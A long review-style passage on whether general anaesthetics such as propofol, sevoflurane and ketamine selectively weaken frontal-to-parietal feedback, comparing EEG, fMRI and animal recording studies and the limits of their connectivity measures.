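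Feedback declined gradually while patients received ketamine, and the fall was significant after they stopped responding. A measure that only tracked the amount of ketamine in the brain would also decline gradually. The recordings ended five minutes after patients stopped responding, so they cannot show whether feedback returned when patients woke. For ketamine, the evidence linking weaker feedback to unresponsiveness therefore comes only from the onset of unresponsiveness.

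### The 18 earlier patients again

For propofol and sevoflurane, Lee and colleagues (2013) applied the normalised measure to Ku and colleagues' recordings of 18 patients. They reported that both drugs selectively inhibited feedback.

Ku and colleagues, however, had found a highly significant fall in feedforward influence in the same patients, using symbolic transfer entropy without normalisation. Normalising could hide such a fall if anaesthesia made frontal activity more predictable from its own past. Both versions are defensible, but the claim that propofol and sevoflurane spare feedforward influence seems to depend on which one researchers choose.

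No trial randomly assigned patients among all three drugs. Patients were randomly assigned to propofol or sevoflurane, but the ketamine patients formed a separate group, with a fixed dose and a different command. The data therefore cannot show whether one drug weakens feedback more than another. This does not undermine the finding that feedback fell within each group, because the researchers compared patients with themselves.

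### Ketamine and the alpha rhythm

Blain-Moraes and colleagues used 28 of the 30 ketamine recordings, leaving out two patients with too little clean data from the waking period. Their work is therefore a second analysis of the 2013 patients, not a replication in new ones.

The researchers focused on the alpha band, here 8 to 14 Hz, because propofol strongly affects it. If propofol's strong frontal alpha rhythm comes from its action on GABA receptors in the thalamus, ketamine should not produce one. If the two drugs nonetheless lead to a common state, the influence of frontal cortex on parietal cortex should weaken under both. The results matched both predictions. Under ketamine, frontal alpha power fell, and the size of the alpha waves did not become tied to the phase of the slow waves, whereas under propofol it does.

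Coherence, one of the two undirected measures, did not change significantly (p = 0.29). The other, the phase lag index, fell (p < 0.001), most of all between frontal and parietal electrodes. The directed phase lag index also fell (p < 0.001). Frontal alpha waves tended to lead parietal ones when patients were awake, but neither led after patients stopped responding. Blain-Moraes and colleagues conclude that the regions remained correlated overall but lost their specific phase relationship.

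The weaker alpha rhythm could also explain the result, because noise obscures small waves more easily than large ones. A frontal lead could have persisted but become harder to detect, which would move the directed index towards 0.5. To test whether the change in power could account for their result, the researchers made surrogate data by swapping the first and second halves of one channel's phase record. The surrogates gave similar values before and after ketamine. But the swap destroys any consistent lead, so the index would be close to 0.5 whether the alpha waves were large or small.

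Their second reply is stronger, because extra noise should also have lowered coherence, which did not fall significantly. Even this is not decisive, because all the channels shared one ear electrode as a reference, and activity there could have kept coherence high.

### The case for a common signature

The feedback estimate fell in all three groups of patients, 48 people in total, even though propofol strengthens the alpha rhythm and ketamine weakens it. A distortion caused by stronger alpha waves might lower the estimate under propofol, but it could hardly do so under ketamine. A phase-based measure that shares little mathematics with transfer entropy also showed a loss of frontal influence under ketamine. With propofol and sevoflurane, feedback became dominant again once patients were awake. On this basis, Lee and colleagues proposed that directional connectivity could provide "a common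 metric of general anesthesia".

Later research supports part of that proposal. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to Consciousness*, pooled six studies with 97 participants and found that connectivity between the front and back of the brain fell under anaesthesia. They searched only for work published from September 2014 onwards, so their evidence is separate from the early patient studies. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, possibly because of differences in study design, anaesthetic protocol or measurement, they suggest. Because they also describe losses in both directions, their analysis is better evidence that anaesthesia weakens communication between front and back than that it weakens feedback in particular. They consider it unresolved whether the loss is necessary or sufficient for unconsciousness.

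Chauhan and Khan still class the direction of frontal-parietal influence as a candidate marker, which nobody has validated for routine monitoring under ketamine. Commercial depth monitors also cannot measure it, because they have electrodes only on the forehead and the measurement needs at least one further back.

### Limits of the design

Ku and colleagues used few electrodes so that anaesthetists could apply the method in an operating theatre. But this meant that two electrodes had to represent the whole of parietal cortex, and eight channels are too few to locate the sources of the signals in the brain. The researchers also placed no electrodes over occipital cortex, at the back of the head, where the alpha rhythm is strongest in people resting with their eyes closed. They therefore could not tell whether ketamine had changed communication between frontal and parietal cortex specifically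 or had altered a rhythm centred further back.

The depth of anaesthesia probably differed between the groups. The anaesthetists increased propofol and sevoflurane until each patient stopped responding and then switched to a maintenance dose, whereas every ketamine patient received the same dose per kilogram. Drug levels in the brain were still changing during the recordings. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give propofol and sevoflurane at equally potent concentrations, and the ketamine study did not match its patients' depth of anaesthesia to that of the other two groups. Some patients may have been much closer to responding than others.

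All the human studies also used failure to obey a command as the test of unconsciousness. This is a particular problem with ketamine, because people may still have experiences after they stop responding. Blain-Moraes and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that a patient's connection to the surroundings probably matters most in the clinic. That would justify using the measure in a monitor, but not calling it a sign of unconsciousness.

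The evidence is also smaller than the number of papers suggests, because the four human papers draw on three sets of recordings, from 10 volunteers, 18 patients and 30 patients. UnCheol Lee, Gyu-Jeong Noh and George Mashour worked on all of them, and by 2014 Lee and Mashour had a patent pending on the use of directional connectivity to monitor consciousness. Blain-Moraes and colleagues defend their re-analysis by pointing out that a new method need not repeat an old result, as when researchers applied dynamic causal modelling and Granger causality to the same propofol recordings and reached different conclusions about direction. That disagreement is also a problem for the common signature, which depends on the direction being right.

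## Propofol studies that disagree about direction

Two analyses with five authors in common reached different conclusions from the same propofol EEG recordings of volunteers in Liège, Belgium. In *Connectivity Changes Underlying Spectral EEG Changes* (2012), Boly, Moran and colleagues estimated frontal and parietal activity from 256 electrodes and fitted dynamic causal models to it. In the best-fitting model, mild sedation made the thalamus more excitable. When volunteers stopped responding, the connection from frontal to parietal cortex weakened, but the connections from parietal to frontal cortex and from thalamus to cortex did not. This supports the three-drug result with a method that models causes rather than only measuring prediction.

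Barrett and colleagues applied Granger causality to data from seven of the volunteers. They concluded that influence rose in both directions between the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. The individual results were more mixed. Over the whole range from 0.5 to 40 Hz, influence rose significantly from front to back in four people and from back to front in four, but only two people showed both rises. The most consistent change was in gamma activity, where front-to-back influence rose in six people, although three of those rises were significant only without correction for the number of tests. Back-to-front gamma influence rose in two people and fell in one.

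Both teams could be right, because a connection can weaken while prediction improves. Suppose posterior activity consists of a contribution from frontal cortex plus random noise with four times the variance of that contribution. Granger causality from front to back is then 0.223. If the frontal waves double in amplitude while the noise stays the same, Granger causality rises to 0.693. If the connection also loses a quarter of its strength, Granger causality is still 0.446, twice its original value. Power did rise in most frequency bands in these volunteers. Barrett and colleagues argue that changes in power cannot affect their measure, because they rescale both prediction errors equally. This is true if someone multiplies a finished recording by a constant, but not if frontal waves grow while posterior noise stays the same.

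Barrett and colleagues suggest other explanations. The two regions lie on a route that slow waves follow during sleep and anaesthesia, so they might become more tightly linked to each other while losing contact with the rest of the brain. An unrecorded source could also drive both regions. An analysis of only two regions cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Five other teams studied propofol with different methods. Nicolaou, Hourris and colleagues (2012) found stronger front-to-back influence in surgical patients (*EEG-Based Automatic Classification of ‘Awake’ versus ‘Anesthetized’ State in General Anesthesia*). Maksimow and colleagues found the same in volunteers, but Untergehrer and colleagues found that this influence weakened. Pullon, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that influence fell suddenly across the whole head (*Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global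 Loss of Cortical Information*). Gómez, Phillips and colleagues (2013) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, instead of EEG (*Changes in Effective Connectivity by Propofol Sedation*). In the table, a dash means that the main results did not concern the waking direction.

| Study | People | Reference or source method | Measure | Stronger direction when awake | Change under propofol |
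|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boly and colleagues | Volunteers in Liège | Sources estimated from 256 electrodes | Dynamic causal modelling | – | Feedback fell, feedforward did not |
| Barrett and colleagues | 7 of the Liège volunteers | Two estimated midline sources | Granger causality, one pair | – | Rose in both directions |
| Nicolaou and colleagues | 21 male patients | One electrode on the frontal midline | Granger causality, pairs of regions | – | Front-to-back rose |
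| Maksimow and colleagues | 10 male volunteers | Average of neighbouring electrodes | Partial directed coherence, 18 channels | Back to front | Front-to-back rose, occipital-to-frontal fell |
| Untergehrer and colleagues | 15 male volunteers | Average of all electrodes | Symbolic transfer entropy, pairs | – | Peak feedback fell, peak feedforward did not |
| Pullon and colleagues | 16 volunteers | Average of neighbouring electrodes | Granger causality, pairs | Front to back | Fell everywhere, most from frontal sites |
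| Gómez and colleagues | 11 volunteers | fMRI, three areas | Dynamic causal modelling | – | Fell both ways between auditory areas |

### Studies in which feedback rose

Nicolaou and colleagues recorded brain activity in 21 men having routine surgery. Each received a rapid injection of propofol, after which most received a propofol infusion and two received sevoflurane. Most also had the opioid remifentanil, and some breathed nitrous oxide. Influence from frontal to posterior regions rose sharply under anaesthesia and dropped suddenly when the patients responded again. The researchers argue that the drop must reflect returning consciousness, because the drug wears off gradually.

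Muscles in the face and forehead also become active suddenly when a patient wakes. Their electrical noise is strongest in frontal channels and can make influence appear to run from back to front. Because this noise fades under anaesthesia and returns on waking, it could produce the pattern that Nicolaou and colleagues found even if communication did not change. The team argued that muscle-relaxing drugs could not explain the result, since some patients had them for only part of the operation, but propofol itself also reduces muscle activity. The position of the reference electrode also makes the result less certain. It lay over frontal cortex, so the strong frontal alpha rhythm that propofol produces would have appeared in the posterior channels too.

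The researchers marked loss of consciousness at the moment of injection and discarded the next five minutes, so they compared waking with established anaesthesia. Their data do not show what happens when a person stops responding. A classifier used their estimates to separate waking from anaesthesia around induction with 98% accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because successive four-second windows shared three seconds of EEG and the team smoothed the estimates over ten windows before dividing them at random between training and testing.

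Maksimow and colleagues avoided the mixture of drugs by giving ten healthy men propofol alone. They raised the dose in small steps every ten minutes and asked the men to open their eyes every five minutes. On the left side of the head, frontal-to-parietal influence at 1 to 12 Hz rose from 0.0015 when the men were awake to 0.0029 during sedation and 0.0035 when they stopped responding. Only the last value differed significantly from waking, and a similar rise on the right was not significant. Occipital-to-frontal influence at 8 to 16 Hz fell on both sides. On the left, it fell from 0.0024 to 0.0010 during sedation and was still 0.0010 after the men began to respond again.

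No estimate differed significantly between sedation and unresponsiveness. Maksimow and colleagues conclude that the rise in front-to-back influence follows the dose of propofol and is not directly related to consciousness. Their evidence for this is limited. The two measurements were only about five minutes apart and the values varied widely among the ten men, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The occipital-to-frontal result is stronger evidence against a signature, because this influence stayed significantly below its waking level in men who could respond.

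In Maksimow and colleagues' waking recordings, back-to-front influence was clearly stronger than front-to-back influence between occipital and frontal cortex. On the right side, however, parietal-to-frontal influence (0.0015) and frontal-to-parietal influence (0.0014) were almost equal. Ku and colleagues reported the opposite waking direction but had no occipital electrodes, so the conflict partly reflects measurements of different areas. Maksimow and colleagues selected the electrode pairs with the clearest changes and chose the frequency bands after inspecting the data. Both choices make chance differences more likely to look like effects.

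### Studies in which connectivity fell

Pullon and colleagues re-analysed recordings from 16 volunteers in Oxford who had received a propofol infusion that increased in small steps over 48 minutes. About once a minute during the infusion, the volunteers had pressed a button to show whether two words were the same. The researchers calculated Granger causality in both directions between every pair of 31 electrodes, which gave 930 estimates. They scaled each person's results so that 1 was a high value for the first two minutes of the infusion.

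In 14 of the 16 volunteers, the estimates changed abruptly around the times when button presses stopped and resumed. For waves of 0.5 to 1 Hz, the median was 0.15 two minutes before volunteers stopped responding, 0.06 two minutes after and 0.01 15 minutes after. Influence from prefrontal and lateral frontal electrodes towards the middle and back of the head fell most, with the median for those electrode pairs dropping from 0.82 to 0.17. Influence from posterior electrodes was weaker to begin with and fell least, though still significantly. This pattern fits a greater loss of feedback than of feedforward influence, although the paper's title uses the word "global".

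An abrupt change during a slow rise in dose is hard to explain as a simple effect of drug concentration. Pullon and colleagues recognise that the evidence still concerns responsiveness, and they suggest that the measure tracks connected consciousness. They also point out that the most affected electrodes lie over areas that people need for the word task. When volunteers began responding again, the measure's median was 0.48, about four times its level when they had stopped, so no fixed threshold separates people who respond from those who do not.

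Blinks and eye movements could account for part of the fall. They produce large, slow voltages, strongest at the prefrontal electrodes, and people stop blinking as they become unresponsive. The researchers excluded stretches of EEG above 200 microvolts, but many blinks are smaller than that. They did compare periods with eyes open and closed, and found that closing the eyes lowered Granger causality modestly and propofol lowered it further.

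Untergehrer and colleagues report a more selective change in 15 volunteers in Munich. Peak feedback fell (p = 0.026), but peak feedforward influence did not (p = 0.42). The lag at which feedforward influence peaked shortened from 65 to 45 milliseconds, and the lag for feedback shortened similarly. Both estimates also rose and fell repeatedly at longer lags, so the result depends even more on the lag a researcher chooses. The researchers suggest that signals travel faster under propofol because they pass through fewer active areas. Their method gives only weak support for this, because each symbol covered 100 milliseconds of EEG, which is longer than the lags they measured. They also had only ten seconds of EEG from each volunteer in each state.

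Gómez and colleagues asked whether propofol weakens feedback when a person hears speech. Eleven volunteers in a scanner heard their own name or a parent's name while awake, mildly sedated, unresponsive and recovered. The model covered three areas on the right side of the brain: the area where sound first reaches the cortex, a higher auditory area and part of frontal cortex. When volunteers were unresponsive, the connections between the two auditory areas weakened in both directions, and these connections later recovered. The connection from frontal cortex back to the higher auditory area strengthened during mild sedation.

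These results count against the idea that propofol leaves feedforward influence intact everywhere, but they cannot settle what happens between frontal and parietal cortex, because the model had no parietal area. The names also produced no significant response in the scans during mild sedation or unresponsiveness, so there was little evoked activity for estimating the connections. Ding and colleagues list another causal-modelling study, by Sanders and colleagues (2018), in which propofol weakened both feedforward and feedback connections between the parietal and occipital cortex of eight patients. Causal-modelling studies of propofol therefore don't always find the selective loss of feedback that Boly and colleagues found.

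### Which differences in method matter

Pullon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to whether researchers analyse two channels at a time or many together. Propofol acts on the thalamus and other structures that influence many cortical areas at once. An analysis that accounts for all the channels removes these shared influences, and the researchers argue that this also removes much of the drug's effect. But if a shared influence causes the measured fall in frontal-to-parietal communication, the fall is not evidence that frontal cortex has less effect on parietal cortex.

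The number of channels analysed together doesn't separate the studies that found a rise from those that found a fall either. Barrett and colleagues found a rise by comparing two regions, although Pullon and colleagues describe their analysis as one of many channels. Nicolaou and colleagues also analysed pairs and found a rise, while Ku and colleagues and Untergehrer and colleagues analysed pairs and found a fall. Only Maksimow and colleagues analysed many channels together. The Oxford recordings are available on request, so other researchers could analyse them in pairs and then with many channels together to find out how much this choice matters.

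The choice of reference does not readily explain the disagreement. Maksimow and colleagues and Pullon and colleagues both subtracted the activity of neighbouring electrodes and studied healthy volunteers on slowly rising doses of propofol, but they found opposite changes in front-to-back influence. The reference does not readily explain the direction of influence in awake people either. Maksimow and colleagues cite several studies that used a common reference and still found back-to-front influence in people resting with their eyes closed.

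Pullon and colleagues found the largest fall in very slow waves, whereas Barrett and colleagues found rises mainly in beta and gamma activity. These results need not conflict, because they concern different frequencies. But Pullon and colleagues also found a fall in the alpha band, which overlaps with the 10 to 20 Hz range where Maksimow and colleagues found a rise in frontal-to-occipital influence.

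The location of the alpha rhythm may explain the results from Turku. Ding and colleagues describe how propofol shifts alpha waves from occipital to frontal cortex. Channels with a strong rhythm have a clearer signal relative to their noise, so they tend to appear to influence the other channels. This would make influence appear to run from back to front during waking and from front to back under propofol. The change would also follow the dose, as Maksimow and colleagues observed. They also note that the apparent sources of influence coincide with the areas where alpha is strongest.

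The Granger models covered different lengths of past signal, from 23 milliseconds in Nicolaou and colleagues' study and 24 in Pullon and colleagues' to 80 in Barrett and colleagues' and 244 in Maksimow and colleagues'. The two shortest models leave out the lags of 40 to 65 milliseconds at which Untergehrer and colleagues found the strongest transfer, yet Nicolaou and colleagues found a rise and Pullon and colleagues a fall. A 24-millisecond model also covers only about 2% of a 1 Hz wave, so it produces a smooth curve across frequencies and cannot cleanly separate slow waves from alpha. Pullon and colleagues found the same pattern when they halved the sampling rate, which suggests that the fall does not depend on one exact setting.

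Maksimow and colleagues suggest that the frequent commands in Ku and colleagues' study created front-to-back influence by keeping frontal cortex active. But the ketamine patients in the three-drug study showed stronger front-to-back influence while resting with their eyes closed, before the commands began, so commands cannot be the only cause. Maksimow and colleagues also suggest that rapid induction explains why others found a loss of front-to-back influence. The Oxford results contradict this, because the volunteers' dose rose slowly and their front-to-back influence still fell.

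No single difference explains all the results. Several may act together, but the studies differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the effects.

### Direction from the layout of the network

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *General Relationship of Global Topology, Local Dynamics, and Directionality*, question what an apparent direction means. The team included UnCheol Lee and George Mashour, who had proposed the common signature. They simulated networks in which every area produces a rhythm of about 10 Hz and each connection pulls the rhythms of the two areas it links closer together. Areas with many connections lagged behind areas with few.

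The lag arises because signals take time to travel. Each area is drawn towards a slightly delayed version of its neighbours' rhythm, and the pull is stronger on an area with many connections. In the simplest version of the model, the sine of an area's lead over this delayed rhythm is inversely proportional to its number of connections. If the sine is 0.4 for an area with two connections, it is 0.1 for an area with eight, which gives leads of 23.6 and 5.7 degrees. The area with two connections is therefore about 18 degrees ahead, or 5 milliseconds at 10 Hz, and appears to drive the area with eight, even if every connection is equally strong in both directions.

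Moon and colleagues then ran their simulation on a map of the nerve fibres linking 78 areas of the human cortex. The areas with the most connections lie mainly at the back of the brain, so the simulation produced influence from front to back. When the researchers divided each area's coupling strength by its number of connections, to remove the advantage of the well-connected areas, the front-to-back direction disappeared. Granger causality and symbolic transfer entropy gave results similar to those from the directed phase lag index, so switching to either one does not avoid the problem.

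The researchers tested the idea in EEG from seven volunteers who received sevoflurane, not propofol. When the volunteers were awake, electrodes with more connections tended to lag in phase (the correlation between number of connections and phase lead was −0.76). Under sevoflurane, the correlation was −0.04. This agrees with the model, but the test was not fully independent of it. The researchers counted only the strongest 30% of links as connections, a cut-off they chose partly because it matched the model. They did not confirm a second prediction, that well-connected areas would have larger waves (p = 0.1), and suggest that the skull may have distorted the signal. In *Structure Shapes Dynamics and Directionality in Diverse Brain Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2017) later derived a mathematical principle for the link between connections and phase lag and reported supporting data from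 three species.

If the argument is right, an anaesthetic could abolish the front-to-back direction of influence without weakening frontal-to-parietal fibres more than parietal-to-frontal ones. The change would mean that posterior areas were no longer central to the network, which could still matter for consciousness but would not be a selective loss of feedback. The argument does not explain the back-to-front influence in Maksimow and colleagues' waking volunteers. It also applies only when signals take less than a quarter of a cycle to travel between areas, which is 25 milliseconds at 10 Hz.

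### Changes during steady anaesthesia

Most of these studies treat the anaesthetised brain as being in one state, but in 2019 Li, Vlisides and colleagues reported that connectivity keeps changing during steady anaesthesia. *Age-Related Changes in Cortical Connectivity During Surgical Anesthesia* (2020) describes similar fluctuations in 45 surgical patients. Their brains moved between distinct patterns of connectivity, some linking prefrontal with frontal areas and others linking frontal with parietal areas. Only eight patients received propofol, and seven of those also breathed nitrous oxide. Changes in the operation or the dose could also have contributed to the fluctuations.

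Such fluctuations matter because the propofol studies used short samples. Untergehrer and colleagues analysed 10 seconds per state, Maksimow and colleagues 30 seconds and Ku and colleagues one minute. Samples taken from the same patient at different moments could differ in strength of connectivity. This would normally add random variation within each study. It would shift a whole group's results in one direction only if the patterns followed a regular course, for example if one was common soon after induction and another later.

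### What the pooled result cannot settle

Ding and colleagues pooled six studies and found that front-back connectivity was lower under anaesthesia than in waking by an average of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.66). The size of the fall is hard to interpret because they call it a crude mean difference, although the studies they reviewed measured connectivity on different scales. The I² statistic was 73%, meaning that an estimated 73% of the variation between results was due to real differences between studies rather than chance. The studies they reviewed covered several drugs, and some used monkeys.

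The pooled figure cannot show which direction weakened, because it does not separate feedback from feedforward influence. The individual studies that Ding and colleagues list had conflicting results about direction. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that feedback fell more than feedforward influence in 52 patients who received propofol or remimazolam, another sedative. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that feedforward influence fell in 14 patients on propofol. Maksimow and colleagues, whose study is also on the list, found that front-to-back influence rose.

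Ding and colleagues may also have missed studies that found no change. They drew their pooled data from a table titled as a list of studies "that found frontal-parietal connectivity altered". To settle the direction, researchers would need to pool feedback and feedforward influence as separate outcomes, include null results, and use the same measure for every recording.

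## Recordings from inside the brain

Every scalp EEG electrode picks up a mixture of activity from several areas, and pooling more recordings would not fix this. Electrodes in or on the cortex record from a known place and largely avoid the muscle noise and blurring by the skull that can create a false direction of influence. Fine electrodes inside the tissue detect both spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another) and the local field potential (the slower voltage changes produced by the surrounding cells). A grid of electrodes on the brain's surface covers a larger area but usually records only the summed activity beneath each contact.

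Surgeons implant electrodes in people's brains only for medical reasons, so most of the evidence comes from animals. Macaque studies typically use two monkeys, but they often report extremely small p-values because each monkey supplies thousands of time windows or pairs of neurons. These p-values show that an effect is unlikely to be chance in those two monkeys, but not that it would appear in most monkeys or in people. Animals also cannot describe their experiences, so researchers judge their state from reflexes, movements or closed eyes. The recordings therefore show what happens when an animal becomes unresponsive, which may not be when it loses consciousness.

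Researchers must choose the recording sites in advance, and an electrode that detects nothing may be in the wrong place. In *Neural Activity Dynamics in Primate Cortex Across Consciousness Levels* (2025), a study of two macaques given sevoflurane, the probes detected no single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of one animal and only a few in the other. The researchers suspect both poor placement and suppression by the drug. They did find transfer entropy from parietal to prefrontal cortex under anaesthesia, which suggests that some feedforward influence persists under sevoflurane.

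### Touch signals under ketamine

In *Disruption of corticocortical information transfer during ketamine anesthesia in the primate brain*, Schroeder, Irwin and colleagues (2016) tested whether ketamine stops a known signal from passing between two cortical areas. They implanted electrodes in the finger area of the motor cortex of three macaques. Two also had electrodes in the primary somatosensory cortex, where touch signals first reach the cortex. An experimenter stroked one fingertip at a time, twice a second, while the monkey sat still. The researchers then used a computer program to predict from the neurons' firing rates which of three fingers was being stroked. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

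Before ketamine, the program was right 89.3% of the time using recordings from somatosensory cortex and 68.7% using recordings from motor cortex. After an injection of 10 mg/kg, the monkeys became completely unresponsive. Accuracy from motor cortex fell to 27.4%, no better than guessing, and recovered to 54.4% after four hours. Accuracy from somatosensory cortex did not fall significantly. Average firing rates stayed about the same in both areas, but the twice-a-second rhythm of the stroking disappeared from the firing of motor neurons, while it remained in the firing of somatosensory neurons.

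A failure in the thalamus could explain the result if the thalamus sent touch signals straight to motor cortex. Schroeder and colleagues argue that it does not, because earlier work indicates that the thalamus sends motor cortex information about movement and limb position, but not about touch. The signal therefore probably failed between the two cortical areas.

Somatosensory cortex is part of the parietal lobe and motor cortex is part of the frontal lobe, so the lost signal was feedforward. The three-drug EEG study had found no significant change in feedforward influence under ketamine. The monkey experiment is good evidence that ketamine disrupts communication within the cortex, but it does not support a selective loss of feedback. Both results can be right, because the monkeys' electrodes lay in neighbouring areas on either side of one groove, whereas the EEG study compared more distant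 regions.

Schroeder and colleagues also calculated transfer entropy for 1,889 pairs of neurons between the two areas in two monkeys, and it fell in every session. It also fell within somatosensory cortex, although neurons there still carried enough information to identify the finger. A fall in transfer entropy therefore does not prove that an area has lost information about the outside world. The finding is not fully independent support for the three-drug study, since George Mashour was a senior author of both studies.

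Kordas describes a related change under propofol in two macaques trained to keep a hand on a button for a reward. Beta waves in somatosensory cortex and in the ventral premotor cortex, a frontal area, became less coherent before the animals stopped responding. Afterwards, neurons that had responded to both touch and sound responded mainly to touch. As with ketamine, touch signals still reached the cortex, but fewer neurons combined them with other information.

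### Stronger coupling under propofol

In *Propofol Anesthesia Increases Long-range Frontoparietal Corticocortical Interaction in the Oculomotor Circuit*, Ma, Liu and Hudson (2019) found that propofol strengthened the coupling between frontal and parietal cortex, although they had expected it to weaken. They analysed public recordings from two macaques, each with 128 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere. Each monkey had received a rapid injection of propofol on two separate days. They focused on the frontal eye field and the lateral intraparietal area, which help control eye movements and have strong direct connections to each other.

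They measured coherence and phase-amplitude coupling, which is the tendency of fast waves to grow and shrink with the phase of a slower wave. To calculate the coupling, they divided the slow wave's cycle into 18 equal parts and found the average size of the beta waves in each part. They then compared this distribution with a flat one:

modulation index = [ log 18 − H(P) ] / log 18

P is the share of beta amplitude in each part of the cycle, and H(P) is the uncertainty of that distribution. The index is 0 if beta waves are equally large throughout the cycle, 1 if they occur in only one of the 18 parts, and 0.24 if they are equally large in nine parts and absent from the other nine.

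An index relating slow waves in the frontal eye field to beta waves in the parietal area rose 27-fold under propofol. A similar measure rose 19-fold between V2 and V1, two visual areas at the back of the brain. Both increases were in the feedback direction, so Ma and colleagues suggest that propofol strengthens the influence of higher areas on lower ones. Slow waves in the frontal and parietal areas also became more coherent with each other, although the electrodes were about 30 mm apart.

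This coupling could arise without frontal cortex influencing parietal cortex. If both areas share a slow wave, and parietal beta waves follow the local slow wave, the frontal slow wave will predict parietal beta waves too. Consistent with this, the frontal slow wave predicted parietal beta waves about as well as the parietal slow wave did. But a shared wave does not easily explain why the coupling of parietal slow waves to frontal beta waves was much weaker. There were also few slow waves to analyse, because each measurement lasted only two minutes. The slowest waves included, at 0.1 Hz, complete 12 cycles in that time.

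Mashour replied in 2019 that two areas with stronger functional connectivity do not necessarily exchange more information. According to Ding and colleagues, he argued that a circuit that is isolated, or has only a few patterns of activity left, can be tightly coupled and still transmit less information.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an awake frontal area has 16 equally likely patterns of activity. A parietal area copies the frontal pattern half the time and otherwise takes one of the 16 at random. The frontal pattern then provides 1.17 bits of information about the parietal one. Now suppose a drug leaves both areas with two equally likely patterns, which always match. The coupling is now perfect, but the frontal pattern provides only 1 bit. If the two patterns also alternate regularly, like the peaks and troughs of a slow wave, the parietal area's own past fully predicts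 its next pattern, so the transfer entropy is zero.

In reply, Mashour explains how both results could be true, but does not show that less information passed between these areas in these monkeys. Ding and colleagues offer another explanation, that the coupling may depend on anatomy. Propofol might strengthen coupling between areas with dense direct connections and, if it suppresses a third area, weaken coupling between areas that communicate through it. Scalp electrodes would mix the two kinds of connection. The recordings are public, so other researchers could test both explanations by measuring transfer entropy between pairs of areas with and without strong direct connections.

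### Brief windows for firing

The main human evidence that propofol's slow waves limit neurons' firing to brief, poorly aligned periods comes from *Rapid fragmentation of neuronal networks at the onset of propofol-induced unconsciousness* (Lewis et al., 2012). Lewis and colleagues recorded single neurons and local field potentials in patients as propofol took effect. According to Kordas, the patients stopped responding soon after a rhythm slower than 1 Hz appeared. Distant areas were out of step, but neighbouring neurons kept their usual timing relative to one another, down to the millisecond.

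Suppose that neurons in two areas can fire for only a quarter of each slow wave. If the waves line up, both areas are active together 25% of the time. This falls to about 6% if the waves' timing is unrelated, and to zero if they are half a cycle apart. At 1 Hz, each active period lasts 250 milliseconds and each silent one 750. A spike takes at most tens of milliseconds to travel between areas, so when the timing is unrelated, about three-quarters of the spikes from one area arrive while the other is silent.

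The macaque recordings only partly fit this account. Ma and colleagues found that slow waves were coherent over about 30 mm. *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex* (Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2023) also describes slow waves and bursts of firing in macaques on propofol as strongly coordinated across areas. Ma and colleagues suggest that the number of synapses between two areas matters more than the distance between them. Doctors placed the patients' electrodes for clinical reasons, so the recordings may have missed many pairs of areas with direct long-range connections. Lewis and colleagues themselves noted that slow correlations present before patients lost consciousness persisted or grew stronger afterwards.

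If slow waves stay aligned along direct connections, poor alignment cannot explain a loss of feedback between directly connected frontal and parietal areas. Long silent periods could still limit how much these areas communicate.

The explanation also fits propofol better than ketamine, because under ketamine, slow waves weaken while patients are still unresponsive. It may fit sevoflurane, because the two macaques given that drug showed the same alternation between active and nearly silent periods, and the silent periods grew longer at higher concentrations.

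### Feedback that fails inside the neuron

Feedback could also reach its target but have no effect there. A pyramidal neuron in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, has short branches (dendrites) near its cell body and a long apical dendrite that extends towards the surface. In one influential model, sensory signals arrive mainly near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives near the top of the apical dendrite. To affect the neuron's output, the feedback has to travel down the dendrite and help trigger a spike.

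Suzuki and Larkum (2020) tested this last step in *General anesthesia decouples cortical pyramidal neurons*. They used light to stimulate the upper dendrites of genetically modified layer 5 neurons in mice (a method called optogenetics), and measured how much of the activity reached the region around the cell body. In awake mice, the stimulation made the neurons fire strongly. Kordas reports that this effect disappeared under anaesthesia. An affected neuron could still respond to sensory signals that arrive near its cell body, but not to feedback that arrives at its upper dendrites. This would explain why sensory responses often survive anaesthesia.

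Ding and colleagues used isoflurane, urethane, and ketamine combined with xylazine, but not propofol or sevoflurane. Sevoflurane is closely related to isoflurane, so it might well have the same effect. The evidence about ketamine is weaker, because xylazine is itself a sedative and could have contributed to the decoupling. The idea that propofol has this effect is still an extrapolation from other drugs.

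The experiment also did not directly test feedback from frontal cortex, because Suzuki and Larkum used light to stimulate the dendrites themselves, not the fibres that carry the feedback. Kordas adds that the upper and lower parts of the cell communicated well only when the cell also received input from the thalamus and from chemical systems that regulate arousal. An anaesthetic could therefore decouple the two parts by acting on these inputs, without acting on the dendrite itself.

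In another mouse study, *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that different anaesthetics synchronised spontaneous activity in the same cells, layer 5 pyramidal neurons, but not in other cortical cell types. They compared nine awake mice with eight mice under each anaesthetic. The synchrony began and ended at about the same time as the mice changed state. Brain size could explain the apparent conflict with the poorly aligned slow waves in Lewis and colleagues' patients. A mouse's cortex is only about a centimetre long, and activity could be synchronised over that distance but still be out of step between distant areas of a human brain.

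### Slower recovery from a disturbance

Eisen and colleagues proposed that propofol disrupts the cortex by making it less stable. Stability here means how quickly activity returns to normal after a disturbance, such as a sound. In the simplest case, the remaining disturbance after t seconds is:

x(t) = x(0) · e^(−λt)

A larger λ (lambda) means that a system recovers faster from a disturbance and is more stable. After a fifth of a second, 14% of the disturbance remains if λ is 10 per second, compared with 37% if λ is 5 per second. The system with the lower λ still recovers, but it is less stable.

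A recording from a few hundred electrodes misses most of the neurons that determine what happens next. To compensate, the researchers included each signal's recent history along with its current value. They fitted a linear model to each 15-second stretch of data and calculated the rates at which disturbances would fade in the model. Their measure of instability used only the slowest tenth of these rates, because these affect stability most. In simulated networks whose true stability they knew, the estimates tracked changes in stability with a correlation of 0.993, compared with 0.714 for a simpler model that used only the current value.

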